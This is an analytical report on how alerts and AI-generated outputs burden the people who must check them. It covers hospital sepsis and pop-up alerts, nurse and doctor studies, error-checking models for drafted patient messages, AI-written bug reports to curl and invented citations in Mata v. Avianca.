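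How staff responded to alerts depended heavily on whether they were personally responsible. One doctor was grateful for alerts about discharge medicines because the doctor would be personally liable for an error. Alerts sent to a whole team got less attention, since each member could leave them to someone else. Sending an alert to more people to make sure somebody acts may therefore lead to less action and more interruptions.

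The interviews have limits. The doctors volunteered, several through the researchers' own contacts, and Newton and colleagues did not watch them work or check their computer logs. People also can't reliably report alerts they never noticed.

As far as Newton and colleagues know, all the alerts were rule-based. They caution that AI alerts could be more relevant but harder to interpret, or so often right that doctors accept them automatically. Automatic acceptance seems unlikely with today's sepsis alerts, and the clinicians in the Kenyan trial seldom fully followed even good advice. The findings about interruption and responsibility probably also apply to AI alerts, because they depend more on the worker's situation than on what triggers the alert.

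### Alerts from a nurse in another building

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) is a study by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. It opens with a nurse called Susan on a twelve-hour night shift. As she goes to check on one patient, a remote "virtual nurse" alerts her to check on another who might fall. Later she checks AI-generated chart summaries and orders for errors. By morning she has dealt with at least eight kinds of AI.

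Susan is a fictional nurse whose shift Wells and Park assembled from the experiences of real nurses. This is a good way to show how several tools can compete for one person's attention. But any one real nurse may not have had such a night, and we can't tell from the story whether eight tools in one shift is normal.

The research behind it consisted of eight focus groups with 16 nurses in six states, and a workshop with about 60, according to a Chinese news summary, 格隆汇's *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026). Unless some nurses attended more than once, the groups averaged two people each, which makes them closer to joint interviews than to ordinary focus groups. All the participants belonged to National Nurses United, a union that Mills Rodrigo, in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, describes as more critical of AI than other American unions. Wells and Park have strong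 views too. They call AI "a marketing term", reject the idea that the country is short of nurses, and blame understaffing on cost-cutting. They acknowledge that their sample is too small to show how common these experiences are or to compare types of hospital.

The hospital company HCA raised the same objection to nurses' complaints about Timpani, its scheduling software. The nurses said it had assigned six shifts in a row, ignored requests for leave and once left an intensive care unit severely short of staff. HCA replied that the opinions of 16 union members cannot measure how well the software works, and that it has saved nurse managers a great deal of time. HCA is right about measurement, but its reply does not refute the incidents. Both sides may well be correct, because software that saves a manager hours on the roster can also leave a nurse, like Susan, spending a week looking for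 someone with the power to change it.

Remote alerts can also divide nurses' time. The Kaiser Permanente hospital where Elven Mitchell works as a nurse requires a bedside evaluation for every alert from a central monitoring team. Mitchell estimates that about half of these alerts are false, Scientific American reports. That is one nurse's impression, and the rate would be lower than that of the sepsis models. Still, a remote nurse who passes on every warning adds an interruption without removing the bedside check. UCHealth's remote nurses, by contrast, do much of the checking themselves. The benefit of a remote team probably depends on how many alerts it resolves on its own.

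False alarms can also slow the response to true ones. An article in American Nurse describes a nurse named Maria who had three false alarms in a month and began to wait before answering alerts while she judged whether they were real. A patient who really was deteriorating would have had to wait during that assessment. Maria still assessed each alert, so the article goes too far in concluding that she had learned to ignore the system. Three false alarms is far fewer than some wards receive in a day, so trust may wear down quickly.

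### Correcting a chart and answering for it

Susan spends much of her shift at a screen "fixing outputs". An opinion piece from the hospital group Advocate Health, Fierce Healthcare's *AI won't fix nurse burnout. Nurses will*, is far more positive about AI charting. It reports that more than 80% of users notice meaningful time savings and that after-hours charting has fallen, although a nurse reviews and edits every AI draft. The group has an interest in presenting its own programme well, but the two accounts do not necessarily conflict. Nurses at Advocate Health correct drafts about care they gave themselves, so they can check them from memory. Susan is working from a summary of a patient's record, which presumably includes events she did not see, so she would have to look for the original entries to check it.

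This problem is acute in handovers after surgery, because the nurse receiving the patient was not in the operating theatre. In *Pediatric nurses put AI-generated surgical handoffs to the test*, Hagland (2026) reports that nurses on children's wards reviewed 117 AI-written summaries of surgeons' notes. They found that AI could make the notes clearer, but questions remained about accuracy and timeliness. A clearer summary helps the nurse only if it is correct and arrives before it is needed.

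Wells and Park also report that nurses often have to work with untested AI tools without guidance on who is responsible when a tool makes an error. This lack of guidance can affect working time as well as fairness. A nurse who expects to be blamed has a reason to check everything, including work a colleague has already checked. If everyone assumes someone else is responsible, as the Australian doctors did with team alerts, errors may go unchecked.

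Melissa Beebe, the UC Davis Health nurse who found the BioButton's notifications vague, says staff asked how quickly they had to respond and got few clear answers. Managers told them the chest sensor, which the hospital later dropped, could help detect strokes caused by bleeding. Beebe objected that changes in heart rate, temperature and breathing come late in such a stroke, after signs such as slurred speech that the sensor could not measure. Nurses would therefore have had to keep checking for early signs themselves while also following up the sensor's warnings.

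### Why some nurses welcome sepsis models

Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, sees both promise and danger in AI. In an interview, *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026), he gave the example of a patient whose heart rate rises over six hours from 87 to 92, then 107, then 125. The last reading sets off an ordinary alarm, but a model that follows the trend might detect the problem sooner. It can also link mild signs, such as one episode of vomiting and a borderline fever, to an old wound infection that the patient forgot to mention, a combination that a busy nurse could easily miss.

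Goettl worries that developers who build tools without nurses may make nursing more burdensome and fail to solve the problem they set out to solve. Informatics specialists can tell developers how an alert moves through the record system, but triage nurses know what happens when it arrives halfway through a patient assessment. Even AI that listens and writes notes can add work, because nurses have to learn to say aloud what they are doing. On a children's ward, the software also has to distinguish the patient's voice from the family's. These are Goettl's expectations and concerns, and Goettl gives no figures for them.

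A sepsis model can reduce work if staff previously treated every patient as high-risk. A nurse quoted by the University of California recalls when every emergency patient went through a laborious sepsis protocol, with repeated visits to give fluids and measure vital signs. An AI model now helps staff identify the patients who do not need it. A model with the same false alarm rate could add work in a hospital where nurses used to rely on their own judgment, but greatly reduce it in one that used to run the full protocol on everyone.

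Surveys of nurses are mixed too. *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) reports a September survey in which 65% described behavioural tracking, but this finding is about surveillance rather than workload. The *Annual State of Nursing Report* (2026), from Incredible Health, a company that helps hospitals hire nurses, gives results from a July survey of 2,240 American nurses. Almost half of those who used AI said it saved little or no time. EMARKETER's *Nurses' AI use surges, but training and time-savings lag as skepticism remains*, which seems to draw on the same survey, reports that 83% of nurses who use AI say its answers are rarely or only sometimes accurate enough to use without double-checking.

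Yet 86% of the nurses who use AI are satisfied with it, according to Incredible Health's *2026 State of Nursing Report* (2026). They may value help with wording or patient education even when it saves no time, much as the Stanford clinicians felt less strained without replying any faster. The survey asked about AI that nurses choose to use, mostly for administrative work. Nurses might be much less satisfied with alerts, which they can't choose.

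### The dialysis patient in Nevada

Checking an alert can be much easier than acting on the result, as happened when Adam Hart refused to give fluids to a dialysis patient after a sepsis alert. The alert appeared while he was listening to the ambulance crew's report, before he had examined her. Spotting her catheter probably took seconds, but the argument with the charge nurse that followed caused a delay and ended only because a doctor happened to overhear.

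The published accounts disagree about what happened next. Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), an Associated Press report, says the patient received a slow infusion of fluids. Scientific American's later article says the doctor ordered the drug dopamine instead of fluids. The doctor may have ordered both at different times, or someone may have misremembered. The hospital would not comment. The accounts agree about the dispute, but neither says how long the delay lasted or whether the woman had sepsis.

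An accuracy test or a computer log would not record the argument or a seriously ill patient's wait for treatment during it. A protocol that let the bedside nurse pause the fluids and call a doctor directly would have shortened the delay, even with the same alert.

Most patients with a sepsis alert are not on dialysis, and the protocol exists because delayed treatment can kill. Encouraging staff to question every order would slow treatment for people who need it. Hart's case supports having a quick way to make exceptions, but it can't show how many patients would need one.

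### Bug reports from strangers

The maintainers of curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices, had to check AI-written security reports from strangers. From 2019 the project paid people who found security flaws in it. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in a blog post, *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), that each report occupied three or four members of the seven-person security team for half an hour to three hours each. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl, so one plausible but worthless report could take up all of that time.

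In a later post, *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg wrote that the share of reports describing a real vulnerability fell from more than 15% to below 5% in 2025. The number of reports the team had to review to find one real flaw, which for hospital alerts is called the number needed to evaluate, therefore rose from under seven to more than 20. If three people spend half an hour on each report, finding one real flaw now takes about 30 person-hours, up from about 10. These estimates use the low end of Stenberg's range and exclude the time needed to fix the flaw.

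Stenberg estimated in mid-2025 that about 20% of the year's reports were AI slop. That much slop would by itself lower a 15% success rate only to 12%, so most of the fall in the success rate must have come from other poor reports, though some of their writers may have used AI less obviously.

The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, to remove the incentive to send junk. It briefly moved its reporting to GitHub, a site for sharing code, then returned to its previous platform, HackerOne, without payments. By April, Stenberg said that a growing number of good reports, most of them made with AI, had largely replaced the slop, and that these reports took hours a day to handle. AI models also improved over the same period, so the end of the payments may not explain the improvement in reports.

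A more accurate tool reduced wasted checking but not the total amount of work. The maintainers now spend their time on flaws and bugs worth knowing about, but they still don't have enough of it. AI has made it easy for thousands of people to search the code for problems, and the same small team has to confirm and repair what they find.

### Six court decisions that did not exist

Invented legal citations take other people especially long to check, because proving that a case does not exist is harder than finding one that does. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger sued an airline in New York over a knee injury, and the airline argued that the claim was too late. One of the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT to research the reply, which cited six invented decisions. A colleague signed and filed it without checking the citations.

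The airline's lawyers told the court that they could not find several of the cases. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, could not find them either. The citations could have had wrong page numbers, or the decisions could have been unpublished, so Castel ordered the passenger's lawyers to produce copies. They filed text that ChatGPT had generated. Castel then asked the clerk of a federal appeals court in another part of the country about one of the supposed decisions, and the clerk confirmed that the court had never had such a case. Castel held a hearing and fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 a little over ten weeks after he had ordered the copies.

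Castel wrote that "the opposing party wastes time and money in exposing the deception" and that such filings also take the court's time from other work. The fine does not measure that loss. The airline's lawyers did not ask for their costs, so the ruling contains no count of their hours, and nobody billed for the hours the judge and clerk spent. Castel dismissed the passenger's claim the same day because it had indeed been filed too late.

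The lawyers could have avoided most of this by taking a few minutes to look up the cases before filing. According to the ruling, they might still have avoided the penalty if they had admitted the problem when the airline's lawyers questioned the citations. Instead, they defended the citations, which created work for the other side and two courts.

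## What workers ask for and whether it works

Clinicians who complain about alerts rarely want to lose all of them. For *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper interviewed 15 doctors and other clinicians who receive alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, and seven people who design or manage them. The clinicians tolerated false alarms about serious dangers but wanted minor alerts to interrupt them less. They suggested showing minor alerts as flags in the chart, or batching them for the afternoon, when they write their notes. They also wanted alerts to stop once someone had acted on the problem. For example, a doctor who had already ordered a blood culture would not get a sepsis warning. Only four of about 444 clinicians answered the first invitation, so these views may not be typical, but the Australian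 junior doctors had similar complaints.

### Fewer and better-aimed alerts

Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee used AI to find where older, rule-based alerts were useless. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) analysed nearly 3 million alerts of 139 types from 2019 and 2020. Clinicians had taken the recommended action in response to 12.3% of them. A machine-learning model used 2,689 details, including ones about the patient, the clinician and the setting, to predict whether the clinician would follow each alert. Other software turned the model's patterns into readable rules. According to one rule, clinicians on the postnatal ward seldom follow a warning against anti-inflammatory painkillers in pregnancy. The matching suggestion is to stop sending the warning to that ward.

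The researchers kept a suggestion only if clinicians had rejected more than 98% of the alerts it would remove. Small numbers can produce such a rate by luck, so the researchers also calculated the probability that the true acceptance rate was 2% or lower. A suggestion passed this test if that probability was above 50%. Suppose a breast cancer screening alert appeared for 1,000 hospice patients and clinicians accepted it 16 times. If every acceptance rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely beforehand, the true rate follows a Beta(17, 985) distribution, which gives a 78% chance that it is 2% or lower, so the suggestion would pass.

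This left 1,727 suggestions. Of these, 76 fully or partly matched changes that the hospital had already made by hand, and interviews with clinical staff supported another 20. Together, these 96 would have removed 9.3% of the alerts, but 92% of that reduction came from two alerts: a prompt to mark a patient as having arrived in bed, and a warning that nobody had yet decided what to do about a patient's home medicines. The figure of 96 may understate the method's success, since by 2023 alerts no longer appeared in the situations that 702 of the suggestions described, mostly because the hospital had retired the alert.

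The method's main weakness is that it learns from what clinicians did, whether or not they were right. One suggestion would have switched off a warning about suicidal patients for staff in a behavioural health department, who seldom acted on it. A reviewer rejected the suggestion and thought the staff might need more training. In the Kenyan trial, where officers often ignored good advice, the same method might have recommended removing the advice. Vanderbilt University Medical Center says the 96 changes would cut pop-ups while maintaining patient safety, but Liu and colleagues did not measure effects on patients.

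Hospitals can probably get much of the benefit without machine learning, because a few alerts tend to cause most of the trouble. At the institution studied in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, eleven of about 1,500 types of pop-up accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff could find most of these problem alerts in an afternoon by sorting alerts by how often they fire.

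Parkview Health, another American hospital system, took roughly this approach. Hasan Ahmad, a doctor who helps run its information systems, described it on a software company's podcast, SeamlessMD's *Parkview's ACMIO Dr. Hasan Ahmad*. Staff reviewed how each alert performed, redesigned some, and retired those that did not change what clinicians did. Ahmad cited one alert that fired 94,000 times in six months and led to action 1% of the time. Parkview cut interruptive alerts by about 25%, or more than 100,000 a month. If each would have taken three seconds to close, this saves only about 83 hours a month across the organisation, so the larger benefit is probably that staff are interrupted less often.

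### Why removing an alert is harder than adding one

Ahmad says nobody gets into trouble for an alert that fires too often, but anyone who turns one off imagines the worst that could follow. The person who requested it may also have left, so nobody has the authority to agree to its removal. In response, Parkview put one committee, which includes clinicians, in charge of alerts from introduction to retirement. Ahmad also wants each alert to have two owners, one who checks that it works technically and one who answers for the result it should achieve. Each new alert has a numerical definition of failure. Staff check it after 30 and 60 days and retire it if it still isn't working by day 90.

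Brigham and Women's has no group devoted to improving its alerts. An information systems team meets monthly to discuss those that clinicians rarely accept, usually 1% of the time or less. To retire an alert, the team has to consult the committee that approved it, which is often reluctant to give it up. So the hospital retires zero to two of its thousands of alerts each month, and even at two a month, retiring 1,000 would take more than 40 years.

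Khan and Schnipper's interviewees gave other reasons for the build-up of alerts. Safety leaders worried more about missing a case than about sending too many warnings, and some did not trust clinicians to do the right thing unprompted. A pop-up is also cheaper than fixing the underlying process. For example, the hospital uses one to make staff complete each patient's medicine list, though hiring pharmacy technicians to help might do more good. The hospital's administration considered an alert successful if it fired as designed, while clinicians wanted it to change what they did for the patient.

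### What happens to patients afterwards

Several hospitals have removed alerts and then looked for harm, mostly without a control group. Ahmad reports that "nothing bad happened" at Parkview. Children's Hospital Association's *How One Hospital Reduced EMR Alerts by 52%* (2026) reports that staff time spent on alerts at Valley Children's Healthcare fell from 143 to 65 hours a month. The hospital moved a reminder to turn patients every two hours from a pop-up to the nurses' task list. In a riskier change, it switched off its early-warning alerts about deteriorating children because staff usually noticed the decline first. The hospital reports no evidence of delayed responses but gives no figures, and a rare delay could easily go unnoticed.

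A study at the University of Iowa, *Transitioning Ineffective Medications on Hold Alert from Interruptive to Noninterruptive Alert* (2025), measured what happened when the hospital replaced a pop-up with a notice that did not interrupt anyone. The pop-up had appeared for patients with at least two medicines on hold for more than 48 hours. Clicks on the alert fell from 33,632 to 305 over six months. The pop-up had apparently been achieving very little, since the median hold lasted 81.5 hours before the change and 85.6 after it, a difference that could be due to chance, and staff did not report more safety problems.

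At Gunma University Hospital in Japan, removing an alert did affect prescribing. Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, studied the removal of two alerts that together appeared about 13,000 times a month. One only labeled a drug as powerful, and prescriptions of such drugs did not rise after its removal. The other warned that the hospital would receive less money for a prescription of seven or more drugs, under a government policy against overprescribing. After its removal, the share of prescriptions with seven or more drugs rose by about half a percentage point. Doctors had ranked this alert the second most troublesome of 35, yet it seems to have influenced some of them. Takizawa and colleagues saw no harm to patients, but their abstract wrongly implies that prescribing did not change.

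The best-designed test concerns bed and chair alarms, which sound when a patient at risk of falling gets up. These are much simpler than AI alerts, but they also call nurses away and are often false. Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, randomly assigned 18 wards in Melbourne either to cut back on the alarms or to stop using them. The hospitals had agreed in advance that the alarms were worth using only if they prevented at least 2 falls per 1,000 patient-days. Cutting back narrowly met this standard, because the data ruled out an increase of more than 2 falls. For wards told to stop, the best estimate was 0.9 more falls per 1,000 patient-days, but the true increase could have been as high as 3.7. Many wards didn't fully follow their instructions, so the comparison is less clear. Still,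 the trial provides more support for reducing alarm use than for ending it.

Clinicians' wish for less intrusive alerts also conflicts with some of the evidence. In *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing*, a pop-up about sinus infections raised the share of patients who got the best antibiotic treatment from 7% to 30%. Acknowledging it took a median of seven seconds. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* finds support from randomised trials only for interruptive alerts, because none of the studies it reviewed had tested quieter ones that way. Staff in the cancer clinics that used pop-ups about smoking responded much more to these than to passive notices. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* therefore recommends keeping the pop-ups but showing each one at most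 two or three times per visit. Limiting a sepsis alert this way would carry the same danger as silencing it.

### Drafts that are quicker to check

Clinicians in the studies that Liu, Liu and colleagues reviewed wanted to know the reasons for an AI result in the case at hand and how certain the result was. They also wanted to open further details only when they needed them. Some said they would look into the reasoning only if a result surprised them. This saves time, but they would then not check a wrong result that looked plausible.

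Links to sources can save time because tracing a vague reference is slow. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 about rare diseases, and it gave references with little more than an author and a year. One, "Wolfe et al., 2016", matched more than 600 articles in a medical database. Tracing each reference took about two to five minutes, so a draft with ten could take about 20 to 50 minutes to check. A better approach, evaluated in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), is for the AI tool to quote the relevant sentence word for word. Software can then confirm that the quotation is real, and the reader only has to judge whether it supports the claim. If this makes checking quicker, fewer errors should go unnoticed, as Lijo's model predicts.

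In practice, people don't always use the help. In *HoT* (2025), people judged AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions. Highlighting the supporting facts cut their time by nearly 25%, to about 47 seconds an answer, but made them more likely to accept the answers. With highlights, they correctly judged 84% of the right answers but only 55% of the wrong ones. In *PaperTrail* (2026), by contrast, 26 researchers trusted the AI less when a display matched each claim in its answer with evidence from the source documents than when they had ordinary citations. Yet they edited the AI's text in much the same way with either. They were short of time, and the display was slow and complicated.

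Guiding people to the statements that most need checking may work better. *U-Lens* (2026) describes an interface that does this for long AI answers. People who were allowed five checks finished the task in 22.3 minutes on average with it, compared with 28.8 minutes when the answer only had marks showing how confident the AI was. The benefit depends on how well the software chooses, because users no longer decide from scratch what to check and will probably miss a false statement that it doesn't flag.

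In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians judged that draft replies from two models managed by their own institution needed less editing than Epic's. The comparison covered only 51 messages, and nobody timed the editing.

### A second AI that looks for errors

Software could also point out mistakes before the clinician reads a draft. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, built an error checker at Stanford that works as follows:

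1. The software searches an archive of about 147,000 past exchanges for up to five messages like the new one, matching the clinician, department and specialty. It retrieves the replies that clinicians sent.
2. A language model reads the patient's message, the draft, details from the record and the past replies. It decides whether the draft contains an error and explains why.
3. If it finds one, the model picks from a list of 59 error codes, such as a wrong name in the greeting or a failure to send the patient for more urgent care.

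A physician then labelled the errors in 100 drafts with the same codes. The researchers compared these labels with those the software produced with and without the past replies.

| | Without past replies | With past replies |
|---|---|---|
| Errors correctly flagged | 30 | 59 |
| False alarms | 102 | 75 |
| Errors missed | 72 | 43 |
| Share of flags that were right (PPV) | 23% | 44% |
| Share of errors found | 29% | 58% |

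The second AI therefore raises many false alarms of its own. Past replies helped a great deal, but 56% of its flags were still wrong. It probably also misses more errors in ordinary use than the table suggests. The researchers tested about equal numbers of flagged and unflagged drafts, although the AI flags only about a fifth of all drafts. The test therefore underrepresented unflagged drafts, where any errors are ones the AI missed.

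Many of the disagreements between the software and the physician were about which problems matter. The software found communication or readability problems in 32 drafts, twice as many as the physician did. The physician found faulty clinical reasoning in 54 drafts, compared with the software's 36. The software was especially poor at spotting breaches of local procedure, which staff may know but never have written down.

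Clinicians already avoid many bad drafts on their own. The error-checking software flagged 0.27 errors per draft in the drafts they used and 0.69 in the rest. Obvious faults, such as another patient's data, were rarer in the drafts they used, while a few subtle ones, such as a missed need for urgent care, were slightly more common. Error-checking software would be most useful for these subtle faults, but they involve clinical reasoning, where it found fewer problems than the physician did.

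Chen and colleagues did not measure whether the flags save time. A flagged draft had 3.3 flags on average, so if each flag took ten seconds to read, they would add about half a minute to a reply that often takes only two or three minutes. The software could instead correct the draft before anyone saw it, but then a false alarm might turn a correct sentence into a wrong one.

A checking model from a different developer might catch more errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), one review by the model that wrote the work and one by a different model together found 56.7% of planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. The researchers made this comparison after the fact, using one of the more favourable pairs of reviews, and even that pair missed over 40% of the errors.

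Hospitals could also save reading time by producing drafts only where clinicians are likely to use them. In the Stanford sample, clinicians used 132 of 1,570 drafts, or 8%. To break even at that rate, each used draft has to save about eleven times as long as an unused one takes to read. Withholding every draft that the checker flagged would remove only a fifth of them, so most of the unused ones would remain. Switching drafts off for whole departments might achieve more, since use varied widely between specialties at the Dutch hospital. None of the log studies tried this or compared short drafts with long ones, although some clinicians complained about length.

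### Training, time to check and clear responsibility

Doctors often ask for training in AI. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* (Hwang, Hejazian and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 surveys of doctors and trainees. Of the 76 that assessed knowledge of AI, 42 reported a strong demand for more teaching. The reviewers estimated that only about 20% of doctors and trainees know a lot about AI. Training might save time by teaching people which outputs need a careful check. The surveys can't show whether it does, because each recorded views at a single moment.

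Some indirect evidence comes from intensive care. In *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, nurses who had a simple reminder of good practice responded to alarms about 15% to 23% faster, while a comparison group did not improve. Faster responses are good for patients but don't necessarily mean less work for nurses. The study also involved ordinary alarms, and checking an AI-written note requires different skills.

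Even trained staff need time to check. The researchers who used PaperTrail had the evidence in front of them but felt too rushed to use it. Modi argues that hospitals should put some of the gains from AI back into staffing and training, which would give staff more time for checking. The drawback is that in a busy team, other tasks would wait longer. Setting aside time for checking makes most sense where a missed error would harm a patient or customer, because Bartolucci and Vivo's model predicts that busy reviewers will check less carefully there. Neither Modi nor the PaperTrail study tested the effect of giving people more time.

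Staff also want to know who is responsible when an AI tool makes a mistake. Hwang and colleagues found no agreement among doctors. Respondents to a survey in Oman favoured shared liability between doctors and manufacturers, those in an international survey placed it mainly on doctors, and those in an Australian survey leaned towards hospitals. Modi suggests that each hospital should at least state when the AI is only advising and who makes the final decision, and should let clinicians override it without extra paperwork. If rejecting advice requires a written explanation and accepting it takes one click, a tired doctor has a reason to accept. This is plausible, but Modi's article is an opinion piece and reports no trial. Easier overrides would also make correct warnings easier to dismiss.

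### Reporting faults and choosing tools

A nurse or doctor who notices a faulty alert needs someone to read the complaint and fix the fault. Brigham and Women's has a comment box, but one manager described most of the comments as very angry, and changing an alert can take months. At Valley Children's, a pharmacist on the alert team called the same kind of comment "gold" because staff explained exactly why an alert was wrong for a patient. The team reviewed the comments every week to decide what to change. These reviews probably contributed to the hospital's results, but it made many changes together, so their separate effect is unknown.

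Complaints alone will miss some faults, because people who get used to a bad alert may stop reporting it. Ahmad recommends regular monitoring for this reason. Of the eleven pop-ups that caused nearly half of the overrides at one institution, three had increased suddenly. A computer can detect such a jump within days.

Front-line staff also want a say before the hospital buys a tool. In Hwang and colleagues' review, 50 of the surveys supported involving doctors early in a tool's design. Brad Goettl, a nursing leader interviewed by Hagland, wants the same for nurses. Consulting the people who will use a tool can expose problems that don't show up in its accuracy figures. For example, Liu, Liu and colleagues describe an AI system in rural Chinese clinics that recommended laboratory tests the clinics could not perform and medicines they did not stock.

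A tool is hard to remove once the hospital has signed a contract and someone has championed it. Ahmad wants the hospital to name an owner for each AI tool and define success and failure as numbers before the tool goes live. Ahmad also wants the contract to require the vendor to supply the data needed for monitoring. Consulting staff takes them away from patients and can delay a useful tool. Most of the support for consulting them comes from opinion surveys and interviews, which can't show that it leads to tools that waste less time.

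### Rules for AI-made work in offices

Office workers often can't tell whether a colleague used AI or checked the result. An employer could require people to disclose which parts AI wrote, so that readers know to look for errors such as invented references. But disclosure can damage the sender's reputation, so people will probably keep hiding their use of AI unless managers treat disclosure as normal. Disclosure also doesn't correct any errors, so the reader still has to check for them.

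A rule that the sender must check the work first could save more time, particularly if many people will read it. Suppose a report goes to eight colleagues and each loses 20 minutes to its errors. Together they lose 160 minutes, so a half-hour check that removed the errors would save 130. The sender also knows what the report was supposed to say. But the sender does all the checking and gets little of the benefit, so some people will skip it. Colleagues could discourage this by returning bad work instead of quietly fixing it.

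A general duty to check is not enough. In *Mata v. Avianca*, court rules required the lawyer who signed the filing to make a reasonable inquiry, but he signed it without looking up the cases. A more specific rule, such as one requiring workers to open every reference and recalculate every total, would be easier to follow and enforce. The workslop surveys suggest why such rules might help, but did not test them.

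### Evidence for each request

| Request | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer alerts | Large cuts at several hospitals; a randomised trial of bed alarms supports cutting back but not stopping | Good for fewer interruptions, limited for patient safety |
| Less intrusive alerts | No clear harm in Iowa, but staff elsewhere responded much more to pop-ups | Mixed |
| Links to sources and marked uncertainty | Faster checking in two experiments; no change in editing in another | Moderate for speed, weak for catching errors |
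| Shorter drafts, and drafts only where clinicians use them | Indirect evidence from computer logs | Weak |
| A second AI that flags errors | 44% of flags right and 58% of errors found at Stanford | Moderate for accuracy, none for time saved |
| Training | Strong demand in surveys; one study of ordinary alarms | Weak |
| Time for checking and clear responsibility | Opinion, surveys and interviews | Weak |
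| Fault reporting and a say before purchase | Hospitals' own accounts and opinion surveys | Weak |
| Office rules on disclosure and checking | Surveys and a court case that show the problem but do not test the rules | Weak |
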